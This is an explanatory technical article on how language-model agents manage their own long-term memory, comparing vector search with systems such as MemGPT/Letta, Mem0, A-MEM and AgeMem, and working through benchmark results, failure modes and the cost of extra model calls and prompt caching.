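# Agentic memory management: how language-model agents store and retrieve their own memories, and what the extra model calls cost

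## What it means for a model to manage its own memory

Agentic memory is a way of building AI agents in which a large language model manages its own records of past work. The model decides what to save and when, when to revise or delete an entry, and when and how to search. The main alternative is vector search, a cheaper method that stores the raw history unchanged, without using a language model. Agentic memory requires extra model calls, which cost money and take time, and researchers disagree about how often those calls lead to better answers. They disagree partly because many papers and products use the term "agentic memory" for systems in which the model makes few of these decisions.

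### Why a model needs an outside store

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In one model call, the model receives a prompt and produces a response. The context window limits how much text a call can involve. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows* defines it as all the text the model can refer to while generating a response, including the response itself, and compares it to working memory. Windows have grown quickly. *MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) lists windows, as of January 2024, of 4,000 tokens for Llama 2, 8,000 for GPT-4 at its release and 128,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. The model page for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* now lists 1,050,000 tokens, of which up to 922,000 can be input. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages.

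The model retains nothing from one call to the next. OpenAI's developer guide *Conversation state* describes each request as "independent and stateless". A chat application seems to remember the start of a conversation because a program resends the earlier messages with each new one.

An agent is a program that calls a model repeatedly to carry out a task. The model's output may contain a tool call, which is a short piece of structured text that names a function, such as searching the web or opening a file, and gives its inputs. The program runs the function, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again, until the model produces a final answer. *Toward Efficient Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a loop of memory, planning, tool use and observation, and notes that each step's output adds to the input cost of the next, which is why agents use far more tokens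 than single questions do. Saying that a model "decides" something in this loop means only that its output determines what the program does next.

An agent's long-term memories have to be stored outside the model, and a program or a model has to select what to store and what to retrieve. The simplest policy, called the full-context baseline, is to keep everything and put the whole raw history into the prompt for every question. This loses nothing before the model reads it, but Omri, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Memory*, give three reasons it falls short. Histories that span many sessions and tool results eventually outgrow any context window. The computation needed to read a prompt grows with the square of its length. Models also recall facts less reliably from long prompts, especially facts in the middle.

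Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists $8 per million input tokens, so a history of 115,000 tokens costs 92 cents each time someone asks a question about it. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million for a prompt that its servers still hold in a cache, which would cut the cost to about 2 cents. But as Omri and colleagues note, caches tend not to last from one session to the next.

Models answer less accurately when prompts are long, though the loss seems to be shrinking. In *LongMemEval*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o only the chat sessions that contained the answer, and it got 87.0% of questions right. With the full history of about 115,000 tokens, it got 60.6%. In *Memory Tax*, He, Zhoubian and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on the same benchmark with a much newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna, which scored 92.8% with only the relevant evidence and 84.0% with the full history.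 The two experiments used different judges, so their results are only roughly comparable.

### How vector search works

Vector search avoids the long prompt by sending the model only the passages that look relevant. It takes five steps:

1. A program cuts the raw history into passages, for instance one exchange between user and assistant, or a fixed number of tokens.
2. An embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers, its embedding. Passages with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions.
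3. The program saves the passages and their embeddings in an index.
4. When a question arrives, the embedding model embeds it too. The program compares the question's embedding *q* with each passage's embedding *p*, usually by cosine similarity, (*q* · *p*) / (|*q*| |*p*|), and fetches the *k* passages with the highest scores.
5. The program puts those passages and the question into one prompt, and the language model writes the answer.

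Only the last step uses a language model, so storing takes no language-model calls and each question takes one. The embedding model runs for every passage and every question, but it is usually small. He and colleagues used one with 0.6 billion parameters alongside language models, some of which had 27 billion or more. Suppose a program cuts a history of 115,000 tokens into passages of 500 tokens and fetches ten for each question. The embedding model processes the 230 passages once. Each question then sends the language model about 5,000 tokens of history, which costs 4 cents at the Claude Fable 5.2 price.

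Embedding search works well when one passage holds the answer. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a user asks how long their commute to work is, months after mentioning that they listen to audiobooks on their commute, which takes 45 minutes each way. The question and the passage are both about the commute, so their embeddings should be close.

Other questions are harder. One asks how many musical instruments the user owns. The answer is four, but the evidence is spread across separate remarks about a piano technician, an electric guitar, an acoustic guitar and a drum set for sale, and a search that misses any of them produces a wrong count. Another asks where the family went on its most recent trip. Passages about Hawaii and Paris both match, and only the dates show which trip was more recent. In such cases, it might help to have a language model organise the material beforehand, for example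 by keeping a running list of instruments or replacing an outdated fact.

Letting a model write its own notes is risky because any fact it leaves out is lost unless the system also keeps the raw text. In August 2024, Wu and colleagues tested two commercial assistants that kept lists of facts about the user, using 97 questions and short histories of three to six sessions. GPT-4o answered 92% of the questions correctly when it could read the whole history. ChatGPT, running on the same model, answered 58% correctly, and the assistant Coze 33%. ChatGPT tended to overwrite important facts as the chat went on, and Coze often failed to record what users mentioned only in passing. Both products are old, but the experiment separates the effect of poor note-taking from the ability to answer. In another test with longer histories, storing extracted facts instead of the raw exchanges lowered accuracy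 overall but raised it for questions that combine several sessions. So whether a model should write the notes depends partly on the questions people will ask.

### Three levels of control

He et al. describe any memory system as three functions. A function *I* turns the history *H* into a store, *M* = *I*(*H*). For a question *q*, a function *R* retrieves part of the store, *C* = *R*(*q*, *M*). A function *G*, always a language model, then writes the answer from *q* and *C*. Designs differ in whether a language model also takes part in *I* and *R*, and whether it controls when they run.

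At the lowest level, the memory contains no language model. Vector search is at this level, and so is full context, in which *I* and *R* pass the history along.

In fixed-pipeline memory, a program calls a language model at set points, such as after every turn of a conversation. The model may have a good deal of discretion within its task, but it cannot skip the call, postpone it or ask for another. In Mem0 (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025), for example, the program has a model extract facts from each new pair of messages and then compare each fact with similar ones in the store. Searching the store does not require a language model.

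In the strict sense, agentic memory means that the model decides when to write or search, what to write or search for, and when to stop. The main example is Letta, an agent framework that grew out of MemGPT. Letta defines agentic memory management as agents controlling their own memory through tool calls, and its agents edit notes inside the prompt and search a larger archive outside it. The program running the model still handles some tasks. In the original MemGPT design by Packer and colleagues, it saves every message automatically, warns the model when the context window is nearly full, and has older messages summarised when the window overflows.

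This freedom means a model can misjudge when to use its memory, a mistake that a fixed pipeline rules out. Letta tests models with invented facts placed either in the prompt, where the model should answer directly, or in the archive, where it has to search first. Some models that did well on the archive questions, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, also made memory calls when the answer was already in the prompt.

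| System | What starts a write | What the model chooses when writing | How a search runs | Level of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector search | The program, for every passage | Nothing | The program fetches the top *k* passages once | No language model in the memory |
| Mem0 | The program, for every pair of messages | Which facts to extract, and whether to add, update, delete or ignore | The program fetches matching facts once | Fixed pipeline |
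| A-MEM | The program, for every new note | Keywords, tags, description, links, and revisions to nearby notes | The program fetches the top *k* notes once | Borderline |
| Letta | Mostly the model, through tool calls | Whether to write, what and where | The model searches through tool calls, as often as it chooses | Agentic |

A-MEM is hard to classify. Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025) call the system agentic and criticise earlier designs for making developers fix in advance when the agent stores and retrieves. But A-MEM also fixes some steps in advance. The program calls the model for every new note, and retrieval is an ordinary embedding search that returns the *k* closest notes. The model chooses which existing notes to link to the new one and whether to rewrite the descriptions of neighbouring notes. Xu and colleagues argue that this is a more fundamental kind of agency than choosing when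 to search, because it changes the structure of the store.

Other researchers classify A-MEM in different ways. Omri and colleagues class it with Letta as agentic, and Mem0 as a system with a fixed extractor. Another classification, by He and colleagues, sorts systems by how they organise their data and lists A-MEM as a flat store. The distinction between A-MEM and Mem0 seems weak, since Mem0's model also chooses what happens to existing entries and can even delete them. On the strict definition, A-MEM is closer to a fixed pipeline with an unusually free model inside it. Its results are therefore evidence about letting a model link and revise notes, but provide almost no evidence about letting it decide when to write or search. The difference also affects cost, because the number of calls A-MEM makes for writing grows roughly in proportion to the number of notes, whereas Letta's depends on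 what the model requests.

### LoCoMo and LongMemEval

LoCoMo is one of two benchmarks that recur in tests of these systems. Maharana, Lee and colleagues introduced it in *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (2024). It is a collection of long conversations between two fictional people. Language models played both parts, each with a persona and a timeline of life events, and human annotators corrected the conversations. The original conversations averaged 9,000 tokens and ran for up to 35 sessions.

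Later papers mostly use a set of ten longer conversations. *AMA* (2026) reports about 16,600 tokens per conversation and 1,540 questions: 841 that need a single piece of information, 282 that combine several, 321 about time and 96 that also draw on general knowledge. Chhikara and colleagues report 26,000 tokens per conversation, and it isn't clear why the counts differ so much. According to *LycheeMemory V2* (2026), the full set has 1,986 questions, and the usual 1,540 leave out the adversarial ones, so a typical LoCoMo score doesn't measure whether a system recognises that it cannot know the answer.

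Even on the higher count, a LoCoMo conversation takes up less than 3% of the input that GPT-6 Astra accepts, and it would have fitted in GPT-4 Turbo's context window in January 2024. No system needs an outside store to get through LoCoMo, so a memory system is worth using there only if it is cheaper or more accurate than putting the full conversation in context.

LongMemEval is more demanding. Wu and colleagues wrote 500 questions about chats between a user and an assistant, and hid the evidence for each in a history made up mostly of unrelated sessions. One question asks how many hours a week the user works in peak campaign season. To get the answer, 50, the model has to combine a session that gives the usual 40 hours with another that mentions that peak season adds ten. Thirty questions rest on a false premise, which the model should point out. One of these asks about the fish in a tank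 that the user never mentioned owning. The shorter version, LongMemEval-S, has about 115,000 tokens of history per question and also fits easily in a current window. The longer version, LongMemEval-M, has about 1.5 million and does not fit in GPT-6 Astra's window.

*LycheeMemory V2* points out that the benchmarks also differ in how many questions share a history. LoCoMo has about 154 questions per conversation, and LongMemEval-S has one per history. A system that uses a lot of compute to build its memory store can spread it over many questions on LoCoMo, but on LongMemEval-S all of it goes toward a single answer.

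Most recent papers score answers with an LLM judge, a language model that compares each answer with a reference and marks it right or wrong. Older measures count overlapping words, which can give wrong answers high scores. In an example from Chhikara and colleagues, the reference says Alice was born in March, but an answer of July still scores well because nearly all the other words match. Wu and colleagues found that their judge, GPT-4o with tailored instructions, agreed with human experts more than 97% of the time. He and colleagues used a different judge, Qwen3.6-27B, on the same benchmark, while Xu and colleagues reported word overlap for A-MEM and no judge's verdicts in their main results. Scores from different papers are comparable only if the judge, its instructions and the answering model are the same, and these often differ.

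## How the agent writes and reads, step by step

Suppose a user tells an assistant that she lives in Paris. In a later conversation she mentions she has moved to Berlin, and some weeks after that she asks for a good restaurant near home. The assistant can help only if it finds the remark about Berlin and treats it as replacing the one about Paris.

An assistant needs one model call to reply to a message, even if it has no memory. The writing counts below leave out that call, so they cover only the calls added by recording the move. The reading counts include the call that writes the answer but leave out any calls to look up restaurants.

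With vector search, recording the move adds no model calls, and answering takes one. The program adds the passage about Berlin to the index and keeps the passage about Paris, without comparing the two. The model has to work out from the dates which city is current, which it can do only if the search returns both passages.

### Writes that the model starts

MemGPT always keeps a small memory in the prompt. Packer and colleagues divide the prompt into three parts. The system instructions explain the memory and its functions, and the model cannot change them. The working context is a fixed-size block of text for key facts about the user and the agent's persona, and only the model's function calls can edit it. The rest is a queue of recent messages and function results, which begins with a running summary of older messages that no longer fit. MemGPT also keeps two databases outside the prompt.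 Recall storage holds every message, and archival storage holds whatever texts the model puts there.

Suppose the working context includes the line "Lives in Paris". When the user mentions her move to Berlin, the program adds her message to the queue and calls the model. The model can respond with a function call that changes "Paris" to "Berlin". The program makes the edit and calls the model again to get a reply for the user, so recording the move takes one extra model call.

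Letta's *Base tools* page lists the current versions of these functions. The working context is now a set of memory blocks. The model can insert a line into a block, replace text in it, or rewrite the whole block, which Letta recommends only for condensing or reorganising. To replace text, the model has to reproduce the old wording exactly, including the spaces, and the tool returns an error if that wording appears more than once. If the block says "Home: Paris" and the model tries to replace "Lives in Paris", the edit fails, and a second attempt requires another model call. Another tool adds text to the archive.

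The model may also put off the write. MemGPT warns it when the window is nearly full, for example at 70%, so it can save whatever seems important. When the window is full, the program removes a batch of messages, such as half a window's worth, and generates a new summary from the old summary and the removed messages, which the model cannot decline. If the model has not recorded the move by then, Berlin remains in recall storage and perhaps in the summary, but the memory block still lists Paris.

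File-based memory gives the model a directory instead of a block. With Anthropic's *Memory tool*, Claude can issue six commands: view a file or directory, create a file, replace text, insert text at a given line, delete, and rename. The developer's application carries out each command on storage the developer controls, so a "file" may be a database entry. The prompt contains none of the files' contents at the start of a conversation, but Anthropic's servers automatically add an instruction to view the memory directory before doing anything else, and to record progress along the way because the context could be reset at any time. This roughly fixes when the first read happens, but Claude still chooses which files to open and what to write in them.

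If the user mentions her move at the start of a new conversation, Claude might use one call to list the directory, a second to open the file about her, a third to replace Paris with Berlin, and a fourth to write the reply. Recording the move adds three of those calls. If Claude had opened the file earlier in the conversation, recording the move would have added only one.

For software projects that last many sessions, Anthropic recommends a stricter routine. In the first session, the agent sets up a progress log and a checklist of features. In each later session, it reads both at the start and updates the log at the end. This gives the agent less choice about when to write, which presumably makes it less likely to forget.

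In *Agentic Memory*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026) present AgeMem, a system with six tools for managing both the store and the prompt. They train models to use it by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outcomes.

| Tool | What the model specifies | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| ADD | The text, and optionally a type and labels | A new entry joins the store |
| UPDATE | An entry's ID and its new text | The new text replaces the old text in the store |
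| DELETE | An entry's ID and a confirmation | The entry leaves the store |
| RETRIEVE | A query, and optionally how many entries to fetch (three by default) | The closest entries join the prompt, and the store stays the same |
| SUMMARY | The whole conversation, or its last *N* rounds | A summary replaces those messages in the prompt |
| FILTER | A description of material to remove | Messages that resemble the description leave the prompt |

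Only SUMMARY makes its own model call, using a separate prompt. FILTER removes every message whose embedding has a cosine similarity of 0.6 or more to that of the description. The paper is inconsistent about what the description should contain. In the tool's definition, it covers what to remove, but another passage gives "a description of what to keep" as an example. Under the same rule, that would remove the messages the model needs.

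UPDATE and DELETE require an ID from an earlier retrieval. To record the move, the model has to retrieve the Paris entry, update it and then reply, so the write adds two model calls. The model can issue several tool calls in one output, but it can't combine these two because the update needs the result of the retrieval. ADD needs no ID and adds only one model call, but it leaves contradictory Paris and Berlin entries in the store for a later call to resolve.

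Yu and colleagues counted how often models used each tool on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 0.92 ADD calls per episode and made no UPDATE or DELETE calls. After training, it averaged 1.64 ADD calls, 0.13 updates and 0.08 deletions. It's hard to say whether the extra updates were useful, because HotpotQA's facts mostly don't go out of date during an episode, and the training rewarded the model for making any update or deletion at all.

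### Writes after every message

Fixed pipelines make the same calls whether the user mentions a new home or the weather. In the 2025 version of Mem0, Chhikara and colleagues have a program send each new pair of messages to a model, along with a summary of the conversation and the ten messages before the pair. The model returns a list of facts worth keeping, which here might be just "Lives in Berlin". The program embeds each fact and fetches the ten most similar memories, presumably including "Lives in Paris". The model then sees the new fact beside the old ones and chooses one of four operations:

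- ADD stores the fact as a new memory.
- UPDATE changes an existing memory.
- DELETE removes a memory that the new fact contradicts.
- NOOP does nothing.

Recording the move adds two calls, one to extract the fact and one to choose the operation. Chhikara and colleagues describe choosing an operation for each fact, which suggests that a message containing three facts would add four calls. But Mem0's *custom update memory prompt* handles all the new facts together, and *MemForest* (2026), which presents a competing design, also describes a write as one call for extraction and one for choosing. A separate process periodically refreshes the conversation summary, which takes further calls.

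The published algorithm handles the Berlin example badly. If the new fact contradicts an old memory, the algorithm uses DELETE, which only removes the old memory, so it deletes Paris without storing Berlin. UPDATE wouldn't store Berlin either, because it replaces an old memory only if the new fact contains more information. "Lives in Berlin" contains no more information than "Lives in Paris", and less than "Lives in Paris, ten minutes from the Gare du Nord".

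The prompt in Mem0's documentation leaves the choice to the model, but its guidance is ambiguous in this case. UPDATE is for a fact that replaces older information on the same topic, DELETE is for one that contradicts a stored memory, and the move to Berlin fits both descriptions. The documentation's example of a deletion also loses information. The store contains a memory that the user loves cheese pizza, the new fact is that she dislikes it, and the deletion leaves nothing about cheese pizza in the store. The result may depend on how the first call words the facts. If it extracts "No longer lives in Paris" and "Lives in Berlin" separately, the model could delete the old memory because of the first fact and add the second as a new memory.

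Chhikara and colleagues also built a version that avoids this loss. It stores facts as a graph, in which a link labelled "lives in" would connect the user to Paris. One model call extracts the people, places and things in a message, and another works out the relationships between them. When a new relationship conflicts with an old one, a model decides whether to mark the old one as invalid, but the program keeps it in the graph either way. The assistant could therefore still answer a question about where the user lived before Berlin. A message like hers requires at least three model calls. In April 2026, Mem0 replaced its 2025 pipeline with one that makes a single call and only adds facts.

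A-MEM keeps the old facts as well, but in a different way. It turns each message into a note, which Xu and colleagues write as

*m* = {*c*, *t*, *K*, *G*, *X*, *e*, *L*}

Here *c* is the original text and *t* is its timestamp. A model call produces the keywords *K*, the tags *G* and a one-sentence description *X*. An embedding model then turns the text, keywords, tags and description into a single embedding *e*. *L* is the set of links to other notes.

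For the new note about Berlin, the program finds the *k* existing notes with the closest embeddings. A model decides which of them to link to the new note, and then whether to revise each one's description, keywords and tags. It might link the Berlin note to the Paris note and change the Paris note's description to say that the user used to live there. The model doesn't change the note's original text, so a bad revision does less harm than a wrong deletion in Mem0. A bad revision could still make the note harder to find if the program recomputes the embedding from the revised wording.

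Followed literally, the equations in Xu and colleagues' paper require one call to write the note, one to choose links and one to revise each neighbour, so a note with ten neighbours would take twelve calls. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the released code handles linking and revision in a single call, for a total of two calls per note. *Memory Type Varies* (2026) also counts two calls per conversational turn. Recording the move therefore adds two calls, plus another two if the program saves the assistant's reply as a separate note.

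### One lookup or a series of searches

Both Mem0's basic version and A-MEM read their stores with a single embedding search, as vector search does, so answering takes one call.

This may not work well for the restaurant question, because "a good restaurant near home" resembles past conversations about bistros in Paris more than it resembles a remark about moving house. If the search returns memories of both cities, the model has a good chance of choosing correctly. Chhikara and colleagues instruct the model in the answering prompt to trust the most recent memory when memories conflict, and A-MEM gives the model the time of each note. But if the search returns only the Paris memories, nothing in the prompt shows that a memory is missing.

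A developer can reduce this risk by fetching more entries. Xu and colleagues fetch ten notes by default, but for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini they fetch 40 or 50, depending on the question's category. Benchmark questions come labeled with their category, but an assistant answering a real user would have to guess it or use one number for every question.

In a search loop, the model can react to what it finds. It decides whether to search at all, writes a query, reads the results, and then either searches again or answers. In outline:

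```
function answer(question, store, max_calls):
    prompt = instructions + notes always in the prompt + question

    repeat (max_calls - 1) times:
        output = model(prompt)              # one model call
        if output contains no search:
            return output                   # the model has stopped
        results = search(store, output.query)
        prompt = prompt + output + results

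    # step limit reached: switch off searching and force an answer
    return model(prompt + "Answer with what you have.")
```

The loop stops when the model produces an output without a search. The step limit `max_calls` prevents the model from searching forever. If the model searches *s* times, with one search per output, answering the question takes *s* + 1 model calls.

For the restaurant question, the first query might be "restaurants near home", which returns several messages about Paris from the spring. Because those messages are months old, the model might next search for "moved to a new city", which returns the remark about Berlin. It might then search for "food the user avoids" before answering. That would take four model calls, but a single lookup would have returned only the messages about Paris.

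Systems implement the stopping rule in different ways. In the original MemGPT, a function call leads to another model call only if it includes a flag named `request_heartbeat`. Otherwise the program waits for the next event, such as a new message from the user, so a model that searches but omits the flag can't use the results in its answer. A newer Letta architecture lets the agent decide when to continue or stop. AgeMem requires every output to contain either tool calls or a final answer, never both, and its training penalises a model for exceeding a maximum number of rounds.

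Loops can run longer than the one in the Berlin example. In *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (2026), two models answering LoCoMo questions from a memory system called SOMEM averaged 5.2 to 7.4 calls and about 20 seconds per question. In AgeMem's tests on HotpotQA, the untrained Qwen3-4B made 4.62 retrievals per episode and the untrained Qwen2.5-7B made 2.31. Training lowered these to 4.35 and 1.95. Yu and colleagues think the trained models searched less because they had stored better information. That's plausible, but the penalty for long episodes might also have discouraged searching.

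The designs compare as follows when nothing goes wrong. The file-based design needs three model calls to answer the question, which matches a worked example in Anthropic's documentation where Claude lists the directory, opens one file and responds.

| System | Calls added by recording the move | Calls to answer the restaurant question | What the store then says about her home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector search | 0 | 1 | Both cities, in separate passages |
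| Letta | 1 | 1 if Berlin is in a memory block, at least 2 if it is in the archive | Berlin in the block, both cities in the message history |
| Anthropic's memory tool | 3 in a new conversation | 3 | Berlin |
| AgeMem | 2 | 2 | Berlin |
| Mem0 (2025) | 2 | 1 | Berlin after an UPDATE, possibly neither city after a DELETE |
| A-MEM | 2 | 1 | Both cities, in linked notes |

The two fixed pipelines make extra model calls for every message when writing to memory, and none when reading. Letta makes its extra call only if the model decides to record a message, and reading takes no more calls than vector search when the fact is already in the prompt. Reading from files takes more calls because the model has to find them first. Claude also receives only the first 16,000 characters of a long file, so reading the rest takes further calls.

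### How each decision can go wrong

The agent can fail to save a fact. The user might mention her move while asking for help with a letter to her bank. The model writes the letter but makes no memory call, and nobody notices. In MemGPT, the remark is still in recall storage, where a later search could find it. With file-based memory, it is lost when the conversation ends unless the application keeps transcripts. In a fixed pipeline, a model always processes the message, but it may treat the move as too minor to extract.

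The AgeMem figures suggest that models sometimes skip writes they should make. The untrained Qwen2.5-7B averaged 0.92 ADD calls per episode, so it stored nothing in at least some episodes, although every HotpotQA question comes with supporting facts that it could have saved. Developers can also cause omissions by accident. Anthropic suggests that they can tell Claude to write down only information relevant to a given topic, and a banking assistant with that instruction might reasonably ignore where the user eats. Claude also usually refuses to save sensitive information, which might include a full home address.

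A model might overwrite a memory by mistake, for example by treating a weekend in Rome as a move there. Mao and colleagues give a cruder example from tests of Mem0's prompts. The smallest Qwen-3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, replaced a fact about the user's car with an unrelated preference about hiking. The 8-billion-parameter version kept the fact about the car.

To see why small models do this, Mao and colleagues switched off particular internal features of the models and measured how much the output changed. In the model with 0.6 billion parameters, they found features that affected the choice between adding, updating, deleting and doing nothing. Features for extracting facts or answering from them became detectable only at 4 billion parameters. Google's Gemma-3 models showed the same order. Mao and colleagues conclude that small models choose memory operations before they can reliably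 represent the facts involved. The evidence is indirect, because they examined only one part of the network and traced only cases that the models got right. Still, it is a reason to be careful about using a very small model for memory management to save money.

A single mistake can erase more in file-based memory. Anthropic recommends that the create command return an error if the file already exists, but the description Claude receives says the command "creates or overwrites" a file, and Anthropic accepts either behaviour. If the developer allows overwriting, Claude could create a new profile that mentions Berlin and erase everything else in the old one.

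Such mistakes are hard to trace because the damaged store looks normal and the error appears only when someone asks about the missing fact, perhaps weeks later. Mao and colleagues built a tool that uses the model's internal features to identify whether extraction, the choice of operation or the final answer was at fault. It was right 76.2% of the time, compared with 73.1% for a language model that read a record of the steps.

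If the memory block still lists Paris as the user's home, the model has no obvious reason to search, so it recommends a restaurant in Paris even though the remark about Berlin is in recall storage. A failed write can therefore cause a failed read. An outdated note stated as fact may be worse than no note, since a model that doesn't know where the user lives would probably search or ask her.

Anthropic's instruction to check the memory directory first makes Claude less likely to skip a search it needs, but Claude then makes memory calls even when a message doesn't need them. There is little evidence on how often models skip needed searches. Letta's tests mostly measure the opposite mistake, unnecessary memory calls. Packer and colleagues tested whether MemGPT could answer questions about old conversations, but they instructed the agent to use its conversation search when answering, so the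 results don't show much about whether it would have searched unprompted.

In a test with 50 questions about Wikipedia, Packer and colleagues found that the right document was often outside the first dozen search results. MemGPT could request more pages of results, but it often stopped before it had gone through them all.

Some models also stopped searching too early in a test with 140 pairs of random identifiers. The agent received one identifier and had to look up its partner. The partner could itself be the first half of another pair, and the agent then had to look up that pair too, through up to four levels of nesting. With GPT-4, MemGPT completed the chains at every length. With GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo, it began to fail at two levels of nesting because the models did not make enough lookups. GPT-4 Turbo did better than GPT-4 on the same task without MemGPT, so continuing to search when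 necessary seems to be partly separate from general ability. These models date from 2023, and current ones may well be less likely to stop early.

The identifier test has a clear end point. In an example from Packer and colleagues, the agent searches for the last identifier it found, gets only one result, and can conclude that the chain is complete. The restaurant question has no such signal, because a message saying that the user lives in Paris looks like a complete answer even if a later message contradicts it. Letta's conversation search can restrict results to a range of dates, so a model could check whether the user has mentioned her home in recent weeks, but it would first have to suspect that the answer had changed.

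## Where the extra calls come from and how to add them up

Recording one move and answering one question about it takes a handful of model calls. An assistant in daily use handles hundreds of messages, and five numbers are enough to estimate how many calls its memory needs over a whole history:

- *T* is the number of turns in the history.
- *w* is the average number of write calls per turn.
- *M* is the number of maintenance calls that run separately from the writes, for example to merge or summarise old entries.
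- *N* is the number of questions people ask about the history.
- *r* is the average number of searches the model requests per question.

Agentic memory then makes *Tw* + *M* + *N*(*r* + 1) model calls, where the "+ 1" is the call that writes the answer. Vector search makes *N* calls, so agentic memory adds *Tw* + *M* + *Nr* calls.

In a fixed pipeline, the developer mostly knows *w* and *r* in advance. A-MEM and the 2025 version of Mem0 both have *w* = 2 and *r* = 0. A pipeline that processes messages in batches can have a *w* well below 1. In agentic memory, both numbers depend on what the model decides, so the developer has to measure them.

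Yang and colleagues calculate an agent's cost as the price of its tokens plus terms for tools, memory and retries, each of which is present or absent. The call formula splits their single memory term into two parts, one that grows with the history and one that grows with the number of questions.

### An invented example

Suppose a history has 400 turns, the agent makes two write calls per turn and no maintenance calls, and it searches three times per question. These numbers are invented but close to those of the designs described above.

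| Questions (*N*) | Write calls | Read calls | Total | Vector search | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 4 | 804 | 1 | 804 |
| 100 | 800 | 400 | 1,200 | 100 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 800 | 4,000 | 4,800 | 1,000 | 4.8 |

The ratio equals (*r* + 1) + (*Tw* + *M*)/*N*. The first term is the number of read calls per question, which is constant. The second is the number of build calls per question, which shrinks as more questions share the store, so the ratio falls toward 4. A fixed pipeline with the same writes and *r* = 0 would have a ratio of 9 at 100 questions and 1.8 at 1,000, and would approach 1.

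Reads grow from one third of the agent's calls at 100 questions to five sixths at 1,000, and the rest are writes. A developer should therefore try to reduce writes first if users rarely look anything up, and reads first if they ask questions constantly.

The 800 write calls are realistic. *Agent Memory as Recommendation* (2026) reports about 440 to 2,270 write calls per history for the systems A-MEM, HippoRAG 2 and T-Mem. On LongMemEval-M, where every question has its own long history, HippoRAG 2 made about 512,000 write calls in total.

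### From calls to tokens and money

The price of a call depends heavily on the model. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* page lists Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, costs one-eightieth as much, at $0.10 and $0.50, for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. If each of the 800 write calls reads 2,000 tokens and produces 200, building the store costs $19.20 with Fable 5.2 and $0.24 with Haiku 5.5.

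The cheaper model may write worse memories, though. Peng (2026), in *MemoryTax*, found that a stronger model answering the questions could not recover what a weaker model had left out of the memory store.

When an agent writes memories, output tokens account for a larger share of the cost than of the token count. *Beyond the Context Window* (Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit, 2026) used Mem0's fixed pipeline to extract facts from 500 LongMemEval histories, which took 122.6 million input tokens and 41.6 million output tokens. If output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, as they do at Anthropic, the output would make up 63% of the bill. Embedding the extracted facts cost under 4 cents, compared with $21.76 for the extraction. At the same embedding price, indexing one of the raw histories for vector search would cost about 0.2 cents, so it's reasonable to treat the cost of building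 the index as zero.

Reading memory in a loop uses more input tokens than the number of calls suggests, because each call resends everything so far. Suppose the prompt starts with 2,000 tokens of instructions, tool definitions, notes and the question, and each search adds 5,000 tokens of results. With three searches, the four calls send 2,000, 7,000, 12,000 and 17,000 tokens, or 38,000 in total. Vector search sends 7,000 tokens in a single call, so the loop makes four times as many calls and uses 5.4 times as much input.

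For a starting prompt of *P* tokens and *d* tokens per search, the total input is

(*r* + 1)*P* + *d* × *r*(*r* + 1)/2

The second term grows roughly with the square of the number of searches. Six searches would use 119,000 input tokens, slightly more than a single prompt containing a whole 115,000-token history.

At the Fable 5.2 price, the input for three searches costs 30.4 cents and the input for vector search costs 5.6 cents. The search itself may also carry a small fee. According to its *Flagship models* price list, OpenAI charges $2.50 per 1,000 calls to its hosted file search, so three searches would add 0.75 cents.

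### What prompt caching changes

Prompt caching removes most of the cost of sending the same text again. The server saves its intermediate results for the start of a prompt, called the prefix. If a later request begins with the same prefix, the server reuses those results and the provider charges less. For Fable 5.2, Anthropic charges $10 per million tokens to save new text for five minutes and $0.20 per million to reuse it.

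In the three-search example, the server caches 17,000 new tokens for 17 cents and reuses 21,000 for less than half a cent. The input costs 17.4 cents instead of 30.4, mostly for reading each search result for the first time. With caching, the cost grows roughly in proportion to the number of searches.

Caching saves the most on long prompts. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026), which measured caching in long agent tasks, reports typical savings of 10% to 45% for prompts of 500 to 2,000 tokens, and larger savings as prompts grew towards 50,000 tokens. Caching therefore favours full context. Ten questions in quick succession about a history of 115,000 tokens would cost $9.20 without caching and $1.36 with it.

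The questions have to arrive before the cache expires. Anthropic keeps cached text for five minutes by default, renewed with each use. Saving text for an hour with Fable 5.2 costs $16 per million tokens. OpenAI guarantees 30 minutes by default, or 12 hours at a higher price. With GPT-6.2 Astra, saving 115,000 tokens for 12 hours costs $2.30, and each reuse costs 4.6 cents. Processing the same history from scratch costs 92 cents per question, so the longer lifetime saves money from the third question within 12 hours but doesn't help a user who asks one question a day.

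The prefix also has to match exactly. Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching* explains that a change anywhere in the prefix makes the server recompute everything after it. This is a problem for agents that edit notes inside their own prompts. In MemGPT, the working context comes before the message queue. If 50,000 tokens of messages follow the line "Lives in Paris", changing it to "Lives in Berlin" adds only one call to the count, but it makes the server process those messages again, which costs 50 cents instead of 1 cent.

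Removing text can cost more than it saves for the same reason. Suppose an agent uses a tool like AgeMem's FILTER to delete 5,000 tokens near the start of a 50,000-token prompt. The next call costs about 44 cents more because the server has to save the remaining 45,000 tokens again. Each later call costs 0.1 cents less, so it would take about 440 of them to recover the extra cost. The deletion might still be worthwhile if the deleted text was making the model's answers worse. OpenAI advises appending new messages instead of rewriting earlier ones, and warns that summarising or truncating a conversation can reset the cache.

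Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, avoids the problem by delaying updates. It loads its main memory file, CLAUDE.md, at the start of a session, and edits to that file take effect only after a restart or when the user clears or condenses the conversation. This preserves the cache, but the agent works from the old version until then. Files that the model opens during a conversation don't have this drawback, because their contents go at the end of the prompt.

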